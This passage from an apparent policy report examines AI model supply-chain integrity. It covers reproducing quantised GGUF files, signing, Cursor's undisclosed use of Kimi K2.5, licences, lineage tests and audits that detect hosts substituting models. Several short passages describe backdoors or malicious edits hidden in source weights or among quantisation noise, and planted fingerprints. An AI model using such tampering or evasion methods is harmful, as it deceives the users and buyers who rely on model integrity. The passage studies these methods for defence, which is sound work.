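Source weights and calibration data were much easier to find. The researchers counted 148 repositories (75%) with reconstructible sources. This is an upper bound, because they counted any repository that named a base model with public weights. For a fine-tuned model, that base may be the parent rather than the version that was quantised. Only 111 repositories met a stricter test, which required the repository itself to include a full-precision GGUF file.

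The researchers then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that disclosed an unusual amount of information. All four held versions of Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and came from the same quantiser. Using only the information on the model cards, the researchers matched just one of the eight files. The cards listed a standard recipe, but the quantiser had customised it for three of the models. The cards also omitted the arithmetic setting.

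With the missing settings supplied, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on x86 processors, the kind in most servers. The eighth came from an older release of llama.cpp that tailors its calculations to the processor, and the researchers never found the quantiser's exact set-up. On arm64, the processor type in recent Apple computers, five of the eight matched. Two of the three failures there differed only in how they stored blocks of zeros, so their weights were numerically identical.

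The importance matrix was harder to reproduce. The researchers recalculated one from the same model and sample text, and none of its 186 entries exactly matched the published version. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but using the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up its weights). Quantisers need to publish the matrix itself and its hash, not just a description of the sample text.

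### How far the results go

The figure of 0 out of 198 measures disclosure, so some of the files may still be reproducible. Three files in the sample matched once the researchers read the recipe from each file's header and tried plausible environments. The result of seven out of eight doesn't predict how the other repositories would fare, because the trial used one unusually open quantiser.

A match alone also doesn't trace a copy to the original publisher or rule out tampering elsewhere in the file. The researchers mostly started from the quantiser's own full-precision file, not the one that Qwen's developer released. They checked the earlier conversion from the developer's file for one model, and it matched exactly, but a customer would need to repeat that check for their own copy. The researchers also compared only the tensors, so they would have missed a malicious chat template inside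 the GGUF file.

Most importantly, re-derivation can't expose malicious source weights. If somebody planted a behaviour in the source weights W before quantisation, an honest quantiser would copy it into the quantised file Q, and everyone who repeated the process would get the same harmful file. Some attacks use source weights that behave normally until somebody quantises them.

An approximate match can't safely replace an exact one. A customer who doesn't know the original environment has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can hide edits among them. Researchers found that about 2 million small, scattered edits to a model with 1.5 billion parameters could pass as ordinary variation under their tests. All three of their statistical tests also missed a targeted set of edits they had made, which led the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

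Checking a random sample of the file doesn't solve the problem either. If an attacker has altered m of a file's N blocks and the customer re-derives k blocks chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one altered block is roughly 1 − e^(−km/N). A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If 100 were altered, the customer would have to check about 810,000 for a 95% chance of finding one, and would probably still have to download the full source weights, so it would be simpler to re-derive the whole file.

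### Why the quantiser's own signature is not enough

Suppose Dana downloads Qwen's signed weights, makes a 4-bit quantised copy and signs it. The signature proves that whoever controls Dana's key signed that file. If Dana had also altered some weights before signing, the signature would still be valid.

Dana could add a signed statement that the copy came from Qwen's weights. OpenSSF plans to support such statements in the next version of its format, and to keep them together in one file. They would help trace copies if someone later found a fault in the original. But a dishonest quantiser could sign a false one. The Coalition for Secure AI wants customers to put less trust in anyone who makes a false claim. This works only if someone can discover that the claim is false, which the study's findings suggest is currently difficult for popular GGUF files.

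The coalition also overstates the legal protection signing gives when it writes that signatures make producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature on a faulty file is good evidence of who released it.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* proposes that quantisers sign a manifest of their inputs: the hash of the source weights, the recipe, the importance matrix, the environment and the file's other contents. Independent parties could then repeat the quantisation and post signed results in a public log, so most customers wouldn't have to repeat it themselves. This would work best if llama.cpp turned off the combined arithmetic operation by default. In the researchers' test, turning it off worsened the model's score on a standard measure of text prediction by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. Another developer proposed the change in July 2026, but the llama.cpp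 project had not adopted it by September.

Large buyers have two easier options. They can use a quantised copy that the original publisher made and signed, if there is one, or they can download the signed full-precision weights and quantise the model themselves. If they quantise it themselves, they know every input and don't need to trust an unknown quantiser.

### Signing a closed model

A closed developer can use the same signing format inside the company. It could sign each training checkpoint, the final weights and the quantised version that its servers load, and have every server refuse unsigned files. It can also run a private Sigstore service so its signatures don't appear in the public log. These checks would detect a file swapped after signing, but not an employee's interference with the training program.

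If Anthropic gives model files to a partner, such as a cloud company that hosts Claude, the partner could also verify Anthropic's signature before loading them. A customer who reaches the model through an API, the interface programs use to send requests to the service, cannot make this check because they have no file to hash.

A closed developer could still give an auditor a dated hash of every version it puts into service. A hash doesn't reveal the weights, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to refuse. If a dispute arose a year later, the auditor could check whether the file the developer handed over matched the hash registered at the time. Showing that the service had run that file would take further evidence, such as reports from the hardware.

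A single signing requirement could therefore place these duties on different suppliers:

| Supplier | What the requirement could ask for | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight publisher that signs a contract | A signed manifest of every file needed to run the model, and signatures on its own quantised copies | Anyone |
| Contractor using someone else's open weights | The publisher's signature if one exists, and a signed hash of the files as downloaded | Anyone with the files |
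| Contractor supplying a quantised copy | A signed manifest of all the inputs to the quantisation, or a copy signed by the original publisher | Anyone with the inputs and enough computing power |
| Closed developer | Signatures from training to deployment, and dated hashes registered with an auditor | Partner hosts and the auditor |

The contractor's duties matter most for open-weight models. If Moonshot doesn't sign Kimi, an American agency can't force it to, but the agency can require the contractor to disclose that the model has no publisher's signature and to account for every change made since the download.

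## When a commercial product is built on an open-weight model

A company can train an open-weight model further, rename it and sell access to it without releasing the new weights. Customers may not know that this closed model was built on an open-weight one. The American company Anysphere did this in March 2026 with Composer 2, a model for its programming tool, Cursor.

### How Composer 2's parent came to light

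Anysphere launched Composer 2 on 19 March and described it as "continued pre-training of a base model combined with reinforcement learning", which rewards a model for good results. It did not name the base model, according to an April letter to the company from the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026).

A developer known as Fynn found the name within hours. According to VentureBeat, Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program on a local machine and read the model's internal identifier, which contained "kimi-k2p5-rl". This pointed to a version of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot had released in January, further trained with reinforcement learning. BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* adds that Moonshot staff tested Composer 2's tokenizer, found it identical to Kimi's and publicly questioned whether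 Cursor had complied with the licence.

Cursor quickly confirmed the connection, and co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base". Moonshot also changed its public position, congratulating Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 20 March. Moonshot said Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership". Fireworks AI also names Kimi as the base.

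Cursor has since been much more open. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and says Cursor compared candidates on how well they predicted its own code, their coding knowledge, and their ability to keep track of a program's state. All three measure ability rather than security. Rush thanks the Kimi team in *A technical report on Composer 2*. Cursor also built its next model, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

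Cursor substantially modified Moonshot's Kimi model to make Composer 2. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. On those figures, Cursor used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot. That is about nine times the European Commission's indicative threshold for treating a modifier as the provider of a new model, so Cursor would probably have to give EU authorities documentation of its changes.

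If customers had known at launch that the parent model was Kimi, they could have looked up its licence, test results and known faults, but not its full training history. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* found published weights but no training code.

In their April letter, the House committees asked Anysphere for its internal discussions about whether to disclose the model's provenance, and for any checks it had made for backdoors or poisoned weights, or its reasons for making none. In a joint report that November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warned that companies can adapt and rename a model and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor may now drop Chinese models because of the geopolitical risk.

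Other companies have voluntarily named a Chinese parent model. The legal AI company Harvey, for example, said its first in-house model was based on Kimi K3 (Chen, 2026, *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*).

### Did Cursor breach Kimi's licence?

Kimi K2.5 came with a modified version of the MIT licence, a permissive software licence. A user quoted the added condition on Cursor's forum, in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*. It requires commercial products or services that use the model or a derivative work to "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 on their user interface if they have more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

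Cursor was almost certainly below the user threshold. The House committees put its daily users at just over a million.

Cursor's revenue was far above the other threshold. Çelebi (2026), in *Cursor hits $2 billion in annual revenue as run rate doubles*, cites a Bloomberg source for annualised revenue of more than $2 billion in early March. That is about $167 million a month, or eight times the threshold. Even the $1 billion that Cursor announced in November 2025, according to Silicon Canals, is $83 million a month. Cursor could argue that Composer 2 is a separate product with its own revenue, but at the March rate, Composer 2 would pass the threshold with only 12% of the company's total.

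Under the public licence alone, Cursor should have displayed the name. If it didn't, it breached the condition, unless its commercial arrangement, which the companies have not published, replaced or waived that duty. Moonshot's statement is good evidence that Cursor had permission to use the model, but it doesn't settle whether Cursor could leave out the name. Only the copyright holder could normally enforce the condition, and Moonshot had publicly welcomed the product.

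A smaller company could have made the same omission without breaching the license. For example, a start-up with $5 million in monthly revenue that fine-tunes Kimi K2.5 and sells access to it doesn't have to display the model's name. It must still include Moonshot's copyright notice in any copies it distributes, but customers of a hosted service don't receive a copy, so they may never see the notice.

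A false statement about origin is wrong regardless of the licence. If the start-up told a ministry that it had trained the model from scratch, it would be lying, even though the licence let it keep quiet. Cursor's launch description was incomplete but accurate, since it mentioned a base model. Leaving Kimi out of a federal bill of materials with a lineage field would have been much more serious.

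A buyer who wants to know a model's parent should ask for disclosure in the contract rather than rely on the licence. The licence protects the publisher, who can waive its terms without consulting the buyer.

### What different licences require

Permissive licences allow almost any use. Attribution licences also require developers to credit the original model publicly, and licences with use limits forbid certain applications. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence does both.

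| Licence | Must a derivative name its base? | Limits on use | Proof of integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Only through the copyright notice in distributed copies | None | None |
| Apache 2.0 | Only through notices in distributed copies, which must also mark changed files | None | None |
| Kimi K2.5's modified MIT | Yes, on the interface, above either threshold | None | None |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes, with "Built with Llama" and a model name that begins with "Llama" | Prohibited uses, and separate permission for the largest companies | None |
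| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, used for the image generator Stable Diffusion | Only through notices in distributed copies, which must also mark changed files | Prohibited uses, which derivatives must pass on | None |

The requirement to mark changed files is the licence term closest to an integrity requirement, but the mark need not include a hash or describe what changed. All these licences also disclaim warranties. The licence for an earlier Kimi model, reproduced in Wind River's *Modified MIT License*, supplies the software "as is" and disclaims any warranty of fitness for a particular purpose. A publisher that gives a model away has little reason to promise more, so a buyer who wants an integrity guarantee will have to pay someone for it.

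Licence terms can also change between versions of a model. For Kimi K3, Moonshot requires companies that run a "Model as a Service" business to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if they and their affiliates earn more than $20 million over 12 months (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The K2.5 threshold was $20 million in a single month. A supplier that upgrades from K2.5 to K3 could go from having to credit Moonshot to needing its permission, and could miss the change if it doesn't reread the licence.

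### How licence terms get lost

NVIDIA's catalogue page for Kimi K2.5 lists NVIDIA's own Open Model License as governing use of the model and puts the modified MIT licence under "Additional Information". A developer who read only the governing terms could miss the modified MIT licence's requirement to display Kimi's name.

The largest study of this problem is *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), by Jewitt, Li and colleagues. They examined the licences of 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, and traced the models into 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of the links between models and applications, developers dropped restrictive terms by releasing the application under a permissive licence. The researchers also encoded nearly 200 licence clauses in a program that looks for conflicts, and found it could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts in applications.

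A wrong licence label doesn't cancel the original terms, but the next developer may not know they exist. Notices required by permissive licences also go missing. In a 2026 follow-up, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt and colleagues traced 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application. About 96% of the models lacked the licence text that their own licences required. Among applications built on models with complete notices, fewer than 6% preserved those notices.

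These figures cover public code, so they don't measure how often commercial products hide a parent model. But they suggest that a supplier who copies licence details from a download page will often get them wrong without meaning to deceive. A buyer should ask for the licence of every model in the lineage, starting from the original publisher's copy.

### Testing lineage with both sets of weights

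When provenance records are missing, an investigator who has both the product's model and the suspected base model can look for inherited patterns in the weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical method for doing this.

A language model's layers contain thousands of hidden units, each with its own weights. The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, because a developer can swap two of them, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. Training starts from random weights, so there is no reason to expect the fifth unit in one model to resemble the fifth unit in a separately trained model. A fine-tuned model, however, keeps its parent's units in the same order.

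The null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. The simplest form of the test goes like this:

1. Compute a similarity score by comparing each unit in one model with the unit in the same position in the other.
2. Shuffle the units of one model at random and compute the score again. Do this T times.
3. Count the shuffles that score at least as high as the original order, and call the number k. The p-value is (1 + k) / (1 + T).

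If the null hypothesis is true, the original order is statistically equivalent to any of the shuffles, so the test gives a p-value of 0.01 or less at most 1% of the time. This holds for any training data, provided that the training method treats all units alike.

Suppose a toy parent model has five units with one weight each, 0.9, −0.4, 0.1, 0.6 and −0.8. After fine-tuning, the child's weights are 0.8, −0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and −0.9. Multiplying the matching weights and adding the results gives a score of 1.94. Five units have only 120 possible orders, so it is easy to try them all, and every other order scores lower. The p-value is therefore 1/120, or about 0.008.

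- **Quantisation:** Rounding the child's weights to the nearest 0.5 gives 1.0, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and −1.0. The original order still has the highest score, so the p-value stays at 0.008.
- **Merging:** Suppose somebody averages the child with an unrelated model whose weights are −0.2, 0.5, 0.4, −0.6 and 0.1. The result is 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0 and −0.4. Its score is 0.58, and 12 of the 120 orders do at least as well, so the p-value rises to 0.10. That would no longer convince anyone.

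Real models have far more units, so a diluted pattern is easier to detect. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair, including models with extensive fine-tuning. The test has no comparable guarantee against missing a relationship, because the chance of a miss depends on how much later training changed the model.

When the parent model is unknown, testing many candidates can produce false matches. An investigator who compares a model with 1,000 unrelated candidates and accepts p-values up to 0.01 should expect about ten. Lowering the cutoff to 0.00001 would reduce the expected number to 0.01, but the simple version of the test would then need at least 99,999 shuffles for each pair.

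A dishonest developer could defeat the simple test by shuffling the units before release, which doesn't affect performance. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a version that first matches the two models' units. Its output is not an exact p-value but behaved like one in their experiments, and the test could identify parts of Llama 3.2 3B that Meta had taken from Llama 3.1 8B.

A positive lineage test shows that two models share an ancestor, but not who copied whom. If two companies separately fine-tuned Kimi K2.5, their models would match it and each other. A positive result is also not evidence that a model is safe. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and those copies would easily pass a lineage test.

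### Testing with outputs only

A customer of Composer 2 can't run the weight test, because it needs both models' weights and only Kimi's are public. They can still send both models the same prompts and compare the answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) measures how often a suspected parent and child model choose the same next token, and compares that rate with the child's agreement with unrelated models. This baseline is needed because any two competent models will finish "the capital of France is" in the same way.

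In trials on more than 600 models with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters, 90–95% of the models that the test flagged as derived really were, and it found 80–90% of all the derived models. This is accurate enough to justify asking a supplier questions, but not to justify a public accusation, because 5–10% of its flags are wrong. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, and Cursor trained it much more heavily than an ordinary fine-tuner would, so the test's accuracy for Composer 2 could be quite different.

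The original publisher can run a stronger test if it has kept a record of the order of its training data. Models tend to memorize text better when it appears later in training, and a fine-tuned copy keeps some of that pattern. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi and colleagues (2025) measured the probability each suspected copy assigned to training passages and checked whether it correlated with the passages' order in training. Across more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two fully open model families, the p-value was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases.

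Moonshot could try this on Composer 2 if the service revealed enough about the model's probabilities. An outside auditor would also need the order of the training data, which Moonshot hasn't published. If the base model were fully open and released with that order, anyone with the same access to the service could try it.

Publishers can also prepare for a dispute before release. A watermark might make the model slightly more likely to use certain words, so that a long enough sample contains a statistical excess of them. A planted fingerprint is a secret prompt to which the model gives an unusual reply. If the reply were eight words chosen at random from a list of 1,000, an unrelated model that picked words from the same list would have a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of producing it. Further training or merging can weaken either mark, and a filter on the service can block the fingerprint's reply, so failing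 to detect a mark is weak evidence that a model is original.

A planted fingerprint is technically a harmless backdoor, so a contract that forbids all hidden triggers would also forbid this way of proving lineage. The buyer could allow it if the publisher confidentially gave an auditor the trigger prompt and the model's reply.

### Cisco's definition and the problem of distillation

All these tests require an agreed meaning of "derived". Cisco, the network and security company, has proposed one in its *Model Provenance Constitution*, which accompanies a free tool that compares models' weights. Under this definition, two models share provenance if they are identical copies or if one descends from the other through further training, distillation, a mechanical change such as quantisation or merging, or any chain of these steps. A shared architecture, tokenizer or training dataset alone does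 not count.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Cisco calls it "indirect descent" and includes it in a definition that it otherwise bases on weights. Including it makes sense because a student can pick up its teacher's errors and biases, and because some licences already count it. The Llama 3.1 naming rule applies to models trained on Llama's outputs, and CreativeML OpenRAIL-M treats distilled models as derivatives.

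But a student model can start from random weights. The null hypothesis of Zhu and colleagues' test counts such a student as independent of its teacher, even if it learned everything from the teacher's answers. Cisco accepts official documents, a check of the model files, and authoritative third-party analysis as evidence. Comparing weights wouldn't help here, so the case would depend on documents or on analysis of outputs and account logs.

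Distillation also makes lineages very long. GPT-6 Astra has many parents, some undisclosed, if training on the AI-generated data that OpenAI reports using counts as distillation. Composer 2 might even have American ancestors. The House committees cite allegations by American developers that Moonshot used fraudulent accounts to distil their models. If such distillation contributed to Kimi K2.5, Cisco's chain rule would connect Composer 2 to those models as well as to Moonshot.

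Procurement rules would work better with separate fields for models whose weights the developer reused and models whose outputs it deliberately trained on. An auditor can test directly whether weights were reused. For outputs, the buyer should set a minimum amount below which the developer need not list a model, because almost any recent collection of web pages contains some text written by AI.

Cisco treats two models as independent when the evidence is ambiguous, partly because a false match could lead to a false accusation about licensing. By that standard, Fynn's discovery would not have established a link, since Cisco does not accept naming conventions as sufficient evidence. The matching tokenizer would not have counted either. Cisco would have classified Composer 2 as independent until Cursor and Moonshot confirmed the link.

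That caution is sensible in a licence dispute but risky in a security emergency. If researchers had found a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, an agency with Fynn's evidence should have stopped using Composer 2 for sensitive work while it investigated. A third label, "unresolved", would work better in both cases.

### Why closed derivatives are harder to test

Fynn's method depended on a mistake by Cursor. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon did the same for Composer 2. Output tests don't need such a leak, but the supplier controls almost everything else they depend on. It can hide token probabilities, add instructions that change the answers, limit the number of queries or update the model during a test. An investigator would also have to show that the service was running the same model throughout.

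The terms of service add a legal risk. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit reverse engineering of their services and restrict using outputs to build competing models. Sending ordinary questions and comparing the answers doesn't obviously break either rule. Extracting hidden details of the model or intercepting traffic comes closer to breaking them, and the company's monitoring systems may flag thousands of automated prompts as distillation.

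That resemblance could spoil the test. US agencies suggested in an advisory on distillation that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies wanted providers to inform legitimate researchers, but a provider has to recognise them first. An investigator who received altered answers could wrongly conclude that two related models were independent.

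A government buyer can avoid most of these problems with a contract that permits lineage tests, sets an agreed number of queries, and forbids the supplier from altering the answers. For a product like Composer 2, the contract could also require the supplier to let an auditor compare the private weights with the public weights of Kimi K2.5. The auditor could work on the supplier's machines and report only the test result, so the supplier would not have to hand over its model.

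## Checking which model a hosted service is running

Moonshot AI has a commercial interest in whether third-party hosting providers really run Kimi, and run it properly, because customers who get bad answers from them may conclude that Kimi is a bad model.

### Moonshot's tests of Kimi hosts

After Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025, users complained about its tool calls, the structured requests through which a model has another program run a search or edit a file. Moonshot found large differences between hosts and published a test, described in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*. It sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service on two measures:

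- **Similarity:** whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's. If Moonshot's copy calls one on 100 requests, the host's on 90, and 80 of these are the same, the score is 2 × 80 / (100 + 90), or 84%.
- **Format:** the share of the host's tool calls that follow the required format.

A model's answers vary from run to run, so even Moonshot's own service doesn't match itself perfectly. It averaged a 76% match on Kimi K2 Thinking, and Moonshot accepts any host above 73%. For another version, K2 0905, the threshold is 80%.

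The latest results in the project's repository date from 15 November 2025. Two of 11 hosting companies missed the similarity threshold for K2 Thinking, and two of 12 missed it for K2 0905. The table shows some of these companies.

| Host | K2 Thinking: similarity | K2 Thinking: format | K2 0905: similarity | K2 0905: format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | Pass | 100% | Pass | 100% |
| DeepInfra | Pass | 87% | Pass | 100% |
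| Together | Pass | 85% | Pass | 72% |
| NovitaAI | 72% (fail) | 96% | Pass | 100% |
| Chutes | 68% (fail) | 83% | Pass | 97% |
| Groq | Not tested | Not tested | 70% (fail) | 100% |
| Nebius | Not tested | Not tested | 51% (fail) | 84% |

A low score doesn't prove that a host swapped the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer running Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used serving program, got far worse results than Moonshot and had to debug the set-up. Moonshot's service also relabels earlier tool calls before the model reads them, and the downloadable weights don't include that step. A high format score is even weaker evidence of which model is running, since a host can force any model's output into a valid format.

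Moonshot has since released a broader verifier alongside Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six checks, covering settings, images, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. Running all six takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers. Moonshot traced many of the early complaints to hosts using the wrong settings. It has also promised a public leaderboard.

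These tests mainly measure quality, so a different model that performed equally well could pass. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it is grading its competitors. Because the code and half of the tool-call test set are public, others can check Moonshot's grades, but a host can also tune its service to the published questions.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

A more general method tests whether two services produce the same distribution of answers, regardless of the answers' quality. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect answers to the same prompts from a trusted reference copy and from the service. They measure how much the two sets differ, then check whether chance could explain the difference.

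Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let P be the reference's distribution of answers and Q the service's, and let k(a, b) be a score for how similar two answers are. Then:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are independent answers from P, q and q′ are independent answers from Q, and E means the average. If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. The similarity score that worked best in the study counts the positions where two answers have the same token.

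Suppose the prompt is "name a colour and an animal", and each side answers four times:

- **Reference:** red cat, red cat, red cat, red dog.
- **Service:** blue cat, blue cat, blue cat, blue dog.

1. The reference's answers form six pairs. Three pairs match in both words and three match only in the colour, so the average similarity is (3 × 2 + 3 × 1) / 6 = 1.5.
2. The service's answers also have an average similarity of 1.5.
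3. There are 16 pairs with one answer from each side. The colours never match and the animals match in 10 pairs, so the average is 10/16 = 0.625.
4. The estimated MMD is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 × 0.625 = 1.75.

To see how often chance would produce a score of 1.75 or more, the auditor divides the eight pooled answers into two groups of four in every possible way. Of the 70 divisions, only the original and the same division with the groups swapped score that high, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

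In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a particular Llama model at a particular company, and found that 11 differed from Meta's reference weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as a different model would have. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could alter the answers. One of them, Together, disclosed quantisation and still passed every test. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together, but the researchers say no provider saw the results before publication. The results are too old to be good evidence about the same companies today, and the tests couldn't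 show why an endpoint differed.

### Newer audits and their error rates

A host that wants to save money without getting caught could send only some requests to a cheaper model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, test for this by asking a service for random digits and strings. Models' answers to such requests aren't truly random, and each model's answers are skewed in their own way. The method also estimates what share of requests went to another model. It could reliably separate 218 of the 272 pairs of commercial models they tried. The other 54 pairs involved either closely related models or an advertised model whose random answers weren't distinctive enough.

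*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test meant to avoid flagging hosts that run the claimed model with unusual settings. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and scores how surprising each of the service's answers would be coming from that model. A host's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor corrects for a shared shift and then counts the answers that are still very surprising. For short answers from one Qwen model, the service fails if there are more than seven such answers out of 200.

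| Audit | Answers collected | What it had to detect | Power | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | Quantised or watermarked model on every request | 77% (median) | 5%, by design |
| Zhang, Zhang and Qin | 80 | Another model on 30% of requests | 85% (mean, separable pairs only) | 1.7% |
| Mei and colleagues | 200 | Another model on 10% of requests | 99% (median) | At most 6.9% at any of 26 honest endpoints |

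Results varied widely around the last median. When a DeepSeek model answered 10% of requests in place of Qwen, the test always detected it. When the substitute was the previous Qwen release, the test's power ranged from zero to 69%, depending on the host and the length of the answers. A host that keeps using the previous version without disclosing it is therefore one of the harder cases to detect. In the same study, adapted versions of two older tests, including Gao and colleagues' method, had no power on short answers once the researchers had set them to tolerate the same range of settings an honest host might use.

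These two newer studies mixed real answers from different models to simulate cheating. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints sold by three unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a service's answers with those of known models. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

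However, four of the 11 failures matched a newer or larger model than the one on sale, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller has little reason to make that kind of substitution deliberately, so some failures may have been test errors or configuration mistakes. In trials with known models, the fingerprint test wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. A correct fingerprint did not guarantee quality either. All three resellers' copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash had one but scored about 37% on a medical exam on which Google's own service scored 84%.

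### What an integrity requirement should forbid

All these tests detect differences, which can have several causes. Substitution is the only cause in the table below that a requirement should always forbid.

| Cause | What has changed | What the requirement should do |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate substitution | The model | Forbid it, even for a small share of requests |
| Quantisation | The precision of the weights | Require the host to disclose the number format, and let the buyer specify one |
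| Software fault | How the machines carry out the calculation | Require prompt notice, repair and a record of who was affected |
| Changed system prompt | The standing instructions added to each request | Require disclosure of changes, and forbid unauthorised ones |
| Sampling settings | How the service chooses among likely words | Require disclosure of the defaults, and forbid ignoring the customer's settings |

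A host may have good reasons to send easy questions to a cheaper model. It can ask the buyer's permission and label each answer with the model that produced it. If the host switches models without permission, the buyer should be entitled to a remedy whether the cause was greed or a misconfigured router, because the buyer can't determine intent from outputs alone, though penalties should take intent into account.

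Banning quantisation outright would make little sense. Moonshot itself publishes Kimi K2.6 in a 4-bit format, and NVIDIA offers a version in a different 4-bit format for its newer chips. Both are reasonable products, but a buyer who tested one should know if the host has switched to the other. Output tests won't reliably reveal a switch. In Mei and colleagues' study, services using 4-bit weights nearly always passed tests that used short answers.

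System prompts need a stricter rule because a few words can change what every user sees. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the instructions for Grok, the chatbot on X. An employee's unauthorised change to the prompt breaches integrity even if every weight is correct.

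Sampling settings cause many innocent differences in output. For example, Qwen's developer uses a presence penalty on its service, which makes the model less likely to repeat words. When Mei and colleagues left such penalties out of their list of honest settings, their test flagged the developer's genuine service in 27% of short-answer audits. If hosts had to disclose their settings, auditors could test with the same settings and would make fewer false accusations.

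### Three faults in Claude

With an open-weight model, an auditor can run a reference copy. Nobody outside Anthropic and its partners can do that with Claude, which made a series of faults in 2025 hard for customers to understand. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains them:

- **Routing:** From 5 August, a few requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load.
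- **Corrupted output:** From 25 August, a configuration error occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely. Some users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and others got obvious syntax errors in code.
- **Compiler bug:** A code change in late August exposed a bug in the compiler for Google's TPU chips, which could make the software drop the most probable next token. Anthropic confirmed that this affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected two other models.

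Some customers noticed worse answers some of the time. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a bad experience while others saw nothing wrong. Anthropic initially had trouble distinguishing these complaints from the usual ones. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

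Only Anthropic could find the causes, because it had the routing records and source code and could work with the compiler's developers. The compiler bug was hard to reproduce even with this access, because it came and went depending on how many requests the chip processed together and whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. A customer who repeated a failed prompt could have received a good answer.

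Claude on other companies' clouds was the closest thing to an independent reference. Anthropic reports that the second and third faults didn't affect those platforms, and that misrouting on Amazon's peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. A customer who compared Anthropic's service with Amazon's in late August might have detected a difference, but they wouldn't have known which service was working correctly or whether the difference came from acceptable hardware variation.

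Anthropic published its explanation on 17 September, according to its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025). That was 43 days after the first fault began. The company says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Its detailed account makes this believable, but customers have no way to check.

Something similar happened in spring 2026, though the underlying service had no fault. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes in the tool around the model. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a new instruction told the model to keep its answers short. After removing individual lines of the instructions, Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and complained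 of feeling "gaslit". Anyone testing the model through the API would have found nothing wrong, so an agency should test the product its staff use.

### Version names, notices and stored answers

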